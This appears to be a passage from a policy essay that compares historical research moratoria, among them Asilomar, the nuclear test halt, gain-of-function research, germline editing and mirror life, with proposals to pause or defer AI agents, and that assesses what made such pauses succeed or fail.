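The letter set no end date, but it asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee during the pause to study the hazards and write guidelines. It also asked for an international meeting early in 1975. Several of the 11 signatories were giving up experiments of their own. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the pause.

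The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) lists 155 participants, including 21 from the press. Much of the discussion was about "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. One group drafted a design for a safer virus overnight, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The geneticist Roy Curtiss volunteered to engineer a weakened strain of *E. coli*, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*.

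On the last morning, participants voted overwhelmingly that work should go ahead with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier but now wanted to resume without such strict rules. The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for government-funded laboratories.

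Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) matched four levels of risk with four levels of containment. It kept the most dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA from highly infectious microbes, on hold. The NIH did not issue full guidelines until the summer of 1976, about 16 months after the pause ended. The seven-month pause was therefore too short to finish the rules, but long enough to agree on temporary ones that let most of the research continue.

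The pause did much less to establish how dangerous the experiments were. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, points out that the answers would eventually have to come from the forbidden experiments. It was 1977 before experts dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous germ, and the end of 1978 before the NIH substantially relaxed its rules. Researchers who stopped building AI agents would have the same difficulty finding out how agents fail.

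The NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. None of the federal bills proposed in the 1970s became law. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance, but its standards were only slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to Time's *Doomsday*. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

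But commercial interest was already growing. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Mertz, who had given up her experiment, had no share in the patent. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and researchers at his university later broke the guidelines in the race to clone the gene for insulin.

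Some European biologists suspected that the Americans had got their results first and were trying to keep others out. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes one scientist's account of this suspicion. It resembles the later complaint that Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown because it was ahead. European governments paid for a high-security laboratory in Heidelberg, which soon became obsolete when regulators relaxed the rules.

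### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958. They had no treaty, and each relied on the others not to resume while diplomats negotiated a permanent ban. The main technical problem was telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Experts from both sides had discussed detection in Geneva that summer, as Scoville describes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, but they had data from only one underground nuclear test. American tests that October showed that detection would be harder than the experts had thought.

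The halt in nuclear testing gave governments a reason to pay for better seismology. *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, by Berkner, Benioff and colleagues, urged the American government to build sample detection networks without delay and to supply new instruments to seismic stations around the world. In September 1959 the Defense Department began the research programme that became Vela, which aimed to detect smaller explosions and develop methods for on-site inspection. But the halt also deprived seismologists of the explosions they needed to study. Vela's first underground nuclear explosion did not take place until October 1963 (dates from the National Academies' *Research Support History*).

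The negotiators made some progress. *Statement by the Prime Minister* (Menzies) reports that in March 1961 the United States and Britain offered to accept as few as 12 on-site inspections in each nuclear country instead of 20, and 19 control posts on Soviet territory instead of 21. But on 30 August the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first bomb two days later.

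The Soviet tests that followed were the largest ever and included one bomb of about 50 megatons. A series like that takes months to prepare, so Soviet weapons designers had evidently kept working during the halt. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. The Soviet series resembles the capability overhang that critics of deferral fear, because the results of work done during the halt appeared all at once.

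The halt had been weak for some time before it collapsed. President Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, and France, which had never joined the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* blames nuclear-weapons establishments for pushing hard to restart testing. That seems not to have been true in Britain, where Moore's archival study, *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found great reluctance to resume and no strong lobbying by the military or atomic scientists.

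In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth explains that they left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to detect small ones. They therefore banned roughly what they could detect without inspectors on each other's territory. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but testing moved underground and the superpowers kept developing new weapons.

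It is hard to say how much the three-year halt contributed to the treaty. Detection research and long negotiations must have helped, but so did the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which made both governments more willing to reach agreements.

### Gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the American government stopped funding new "gain-of-function" experiments, which make viruses such as bird flu, SARS and MERS spread more easily or cause worse disease. *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017) attributes the decision to safety breaches with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. The pause stopped 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. It did not apply to privately funded researchers or other countries.

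The US government paused funding for gain-of-function research while it wrote a policy for deciding which experiments to fund, which took more than three years. The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department published the policy as a framework. Under the framework, a department panel reviews risky proposals before the NIH can fund them. Experts welcomed it, but CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some still saw important gaps, such as a lack of guidance on how researchers should publish dangerous results.

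Hardly any research went through the new process. The health department (HHS) lists only three reviewed projects on its web page about the framework, and the 2014 pause had already covered two of them. Either very few experiments were dangerous enough to need review, or the definition was too narrow, as critics increasingly believed after the Covid-19 pandemic began. The first pause was supposed to produce rules for this research, but more than ten years later the government paused again to write them. On 5 May 2025, the day before a broader policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy.

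### Heritable genome editing

In December 2015, scientists at an international summit in Washington considered whether doctors should gene-edit human embryos that would develop into children, who would pass on the changes. The organisers concluded that this would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that a particular use was appropriate. Laboratory research could continue. Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) called the result a slow-down, while the news article it linked to called it a moratorium.

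The scientists had followed the example of 1974 quite closely. *Trust in Science* notes that both times, informal discussions led to a published letter, which led to a large conference. David Baltimore helped organise Asilomar and also chaired the summit. But while the NIH turned the Asilomar statement into rules within a day, no single organisation could turn the summit's statement into rules for every country.

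In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators found that he had raised his own money and avoided supervision, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Other scientists condemned the experiment, but they learned of it too late to stop it.

After He Jiankui edited human embryos to resist HIV, most scientists in the field asked for stronger restraint. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists proposed that countries voluntarily ban heritable genome editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, while they set up a framework for later decisions. A summit in 2023 found heritable editing still unacceptable, and in May 2025 three gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. He Jiankui broke the agreement without destroying support for it,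 partly because there was little demand for the procedure, since people with HIV can already have children without passing on the virus.

### Mirror life and the 2023 AI letter

Many of the molecules in living things exist in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror organism would be built from the reversed forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to build such organisms, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria.

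Since then, scientists have agreed on far more than governments have. Participants at a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar declared that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But Britain's public research funder only added mirror life to its guidance on research that could be misused, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that no moratorium had followed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also found that policy commitments lagged behind scientific agreement.

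Holding off on creating mirror life has required little sacrifice so far, because it may be 10 to 30 years away, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026). Restricting the research that leads towards it would require more, because mirror-image molecules could make good medicines. Scientists therefore have to decide how far to pursue them. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the near-unanimous opposition to it would suggest.

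In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute made the best-known request to pause AI. In an open letter, it asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

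No leading laboratory agreed to stop, and no government required one to. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he set up xAI, which would train its own large models. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a pause. Most signatories of the AI letter were not training the systems they wanted to stop, whereas in 1974 Berg and several of his co-signatories could begin the pause by stopping their own experiments.

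### Comparing the cases

| Case | Whom it covered | How long it lasted | What it produced | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists worldwide, for two kinds of experiment | 7 months (1974–75) | Interim rules, then US guidelines in 1976 | Scientists voted to resume with safeguards |
| Nuclear tests | United States, Britain and Soviet Union | 34 months (1958–61) | Detection research and groundwork for the 1963 treaty | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
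| Gain-of-function research | Researchers with US federal funding | 38 months (2014–17) | A review framework that had covered three projects | The NIH lifted it, but a new suspension followed in 2025 |
| Heritable genome editing | Scientists and doctors worldwide, without legal force | 35 months until the announced births (2015–18) | Further statements and proposals for a fixed ban | He Jiankui broke it, but most scientists still support it |
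| Mirror life | Scientists worldwide, without legal force | Since December 2024 | Statements and conferences | It continues, and nobody can yet build mirror life |
| AI systems beyond GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | 0 of the 6 months requested | None of the shared protocols | It never began |

The small size of the research community probably helped the 1974 moratorium. Most of the leading researchers could fit into one conference centre, and they depended on one another's good opinion. But the nuclear halt involved only three countries and still collapsed. Whether the participants see one another as colleagues or enemies probably matters more than how many there are.

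Rules were easier to enforce when research had one main funder. The NIH could stop 21 gain-of-function projects by withholding money, and it turned the Asilomar statement into rules for the research it funded. It had no such power over research it didn't fund, as He Jiankui's experiment showed. The leading AI companies pay for their own research from sales and investment, so no public funder has similar power over them. The suppliers of advanced chips come closest, which is one reason so many proposals for restraining AI rely on limiting computing power.

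The clearest difference between the cases is whether the pause had a goal that somebody could achieve. The 1974 letter asked a particular agency for guidelines and set a rough date for a meeting. The 2015 summit made germline editing depend on broad societal consensus, which no organisation can produce or certify. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence has the same weakness. Carlsmith's safety cases are closer to the Asilomar approach, in which stronger safeguards allowed riskier work.

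The pause on gain-of-function research ended as planned, with a finished framework, but the framework covered so little that the dispute continued. Producing a document is therefore not enough to show that a pause succeeded.

A fixed end date seems to have mattered less. The AI letter asked for a pause of a specific length, and it failed. Scientists and governments sometimes extended pauses that were first set to be short. In January 2012, bird flu researchers announced a 60-day pause that lasted a year, and Eisenhower first offered to stop nuclear tests for one year. An end date may make a pause easier to accept, but it is a poor estimate of how long the work will take.

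Being able to detect violations did not prevent them. Everyone could detect the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961, which the Soviet government had announced in advance. Detection let the United States respond within two weeks, and it made the 1963 treaty acceptable because neither side had to trust the other about atmospheric tests. Large AI training runs, like atmospheric tests, are hard to hide. Running an existing model as an agent is more like a small underground test, which inspectors could easily confuse with something harmless.

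These comparisons cannot show which condition matters most, because there are only six cases and recombinant DNA had nearly all the advantages at once: a small community, one main funder and a clear deliverable. The danger also turned out to be minimal. If a recombinant germ had caused an epidemic in 1977, historians might now describe the same seven months as far too short. Fredrickson argues that it is unfair to judge Asilomar by later knowledge of the risks or benefits, and by his standard the scientists did well with what they knew.

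### Where the analogy with AI agents fails

*The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written partly to prepare for risks from AI, examines how easily scientists could delay their research. In 1974 it was fairly easy. The biologists gave up some worthwhile experiments, but they could work on something else, and no customers depended on the results. By September 2026, agents were already drafting over 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, so even a limited restriction on them would affect many people who had no part in the decision.

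None of the biological or nuclear cases involved a widely used technology that was closely related to the forbidden one and could speed up research on it. IVF comes closest to mass use. Clinics in many countries offer it, and He Jiankui needed it for his experiment, but it does not help scientists invent gene-editing methods faster. Mirror-image enzymes could help researchers build a mirror organism, but only a few specialists use them. By contrast, millions of people use AI tools, and programmers already use them to build better AI.

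A pause on agents would therefore differ from the pause on recombinant DNA even if it lasted just as long. Biologists in 1974 could resume roughly where they had stopped. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months in the underlying models, a seven-month deferral would end with a jump of

$$2^{7/3.6} \approx 3.8$$

times, or about twice if only half the doublings continued. For a deferral as long as the nuclear halt, half the doublings would already mean a jump of about 26 times. The main historical lesson for timing may be that the 1974 pause was short and scientists immediately replaced it with rules, so there was little time for pressure to build up.

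### A military technology that most countries gave up

Supporters of deferral can reply that people have sometimes held back technologies with obvious military value, and biological weapons are the best example. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall report that the treaty has 188 member states and that there was no documented attack by one state on another with a biological agent in its first 50 years.

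This example also answers part of the objection that close relatives of the restricted technology are in mass use. Laboratories and factories use the same microbes and equipment to make vaccines and medicines, so the treaty bans a purpose rather than the underlying technology. Deferring agency would similarly allow people to use a model as a tool but not as an agent.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of verification, partly because inspectors would struggle to tell a weapons programme from legitimate research. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. Most countries still refrained from building biological weapons, probably because they did not think they needed them. Nixon's advisers considered germs unreliable on the battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear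 weapons to deter an attack.

If Aguirre is right that AI tools can replace most of what agents offer, governments could give up agents and lose fairly little, much as the United States did when it gave up germ weapons. The rapid spread of coding agents suggests that many customers disagree, at least when they can choose freely.

### The pauses that people remember

All these cases are well known, so they are a biased sample, and the bias could be large. Suppose, for example, that scientists called for 40 pauses, and their colleagues followed 10 and ignored 30. If historians remember 80% of the pauses that were followed but only 20% of those that were ignored, they will study eight successes and six failures. Pauses will appear to work 57% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

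The bias can also run the other way. Researchers who quietly decide against a dangerous experiment leave no open letter or conference for historians to study, and nobody has a reason to write about a pause that prevented an accident. Mertz gave up her experiment three years before the 1974 letter, and historians know about her decision mainly because of the public controversy that followed.
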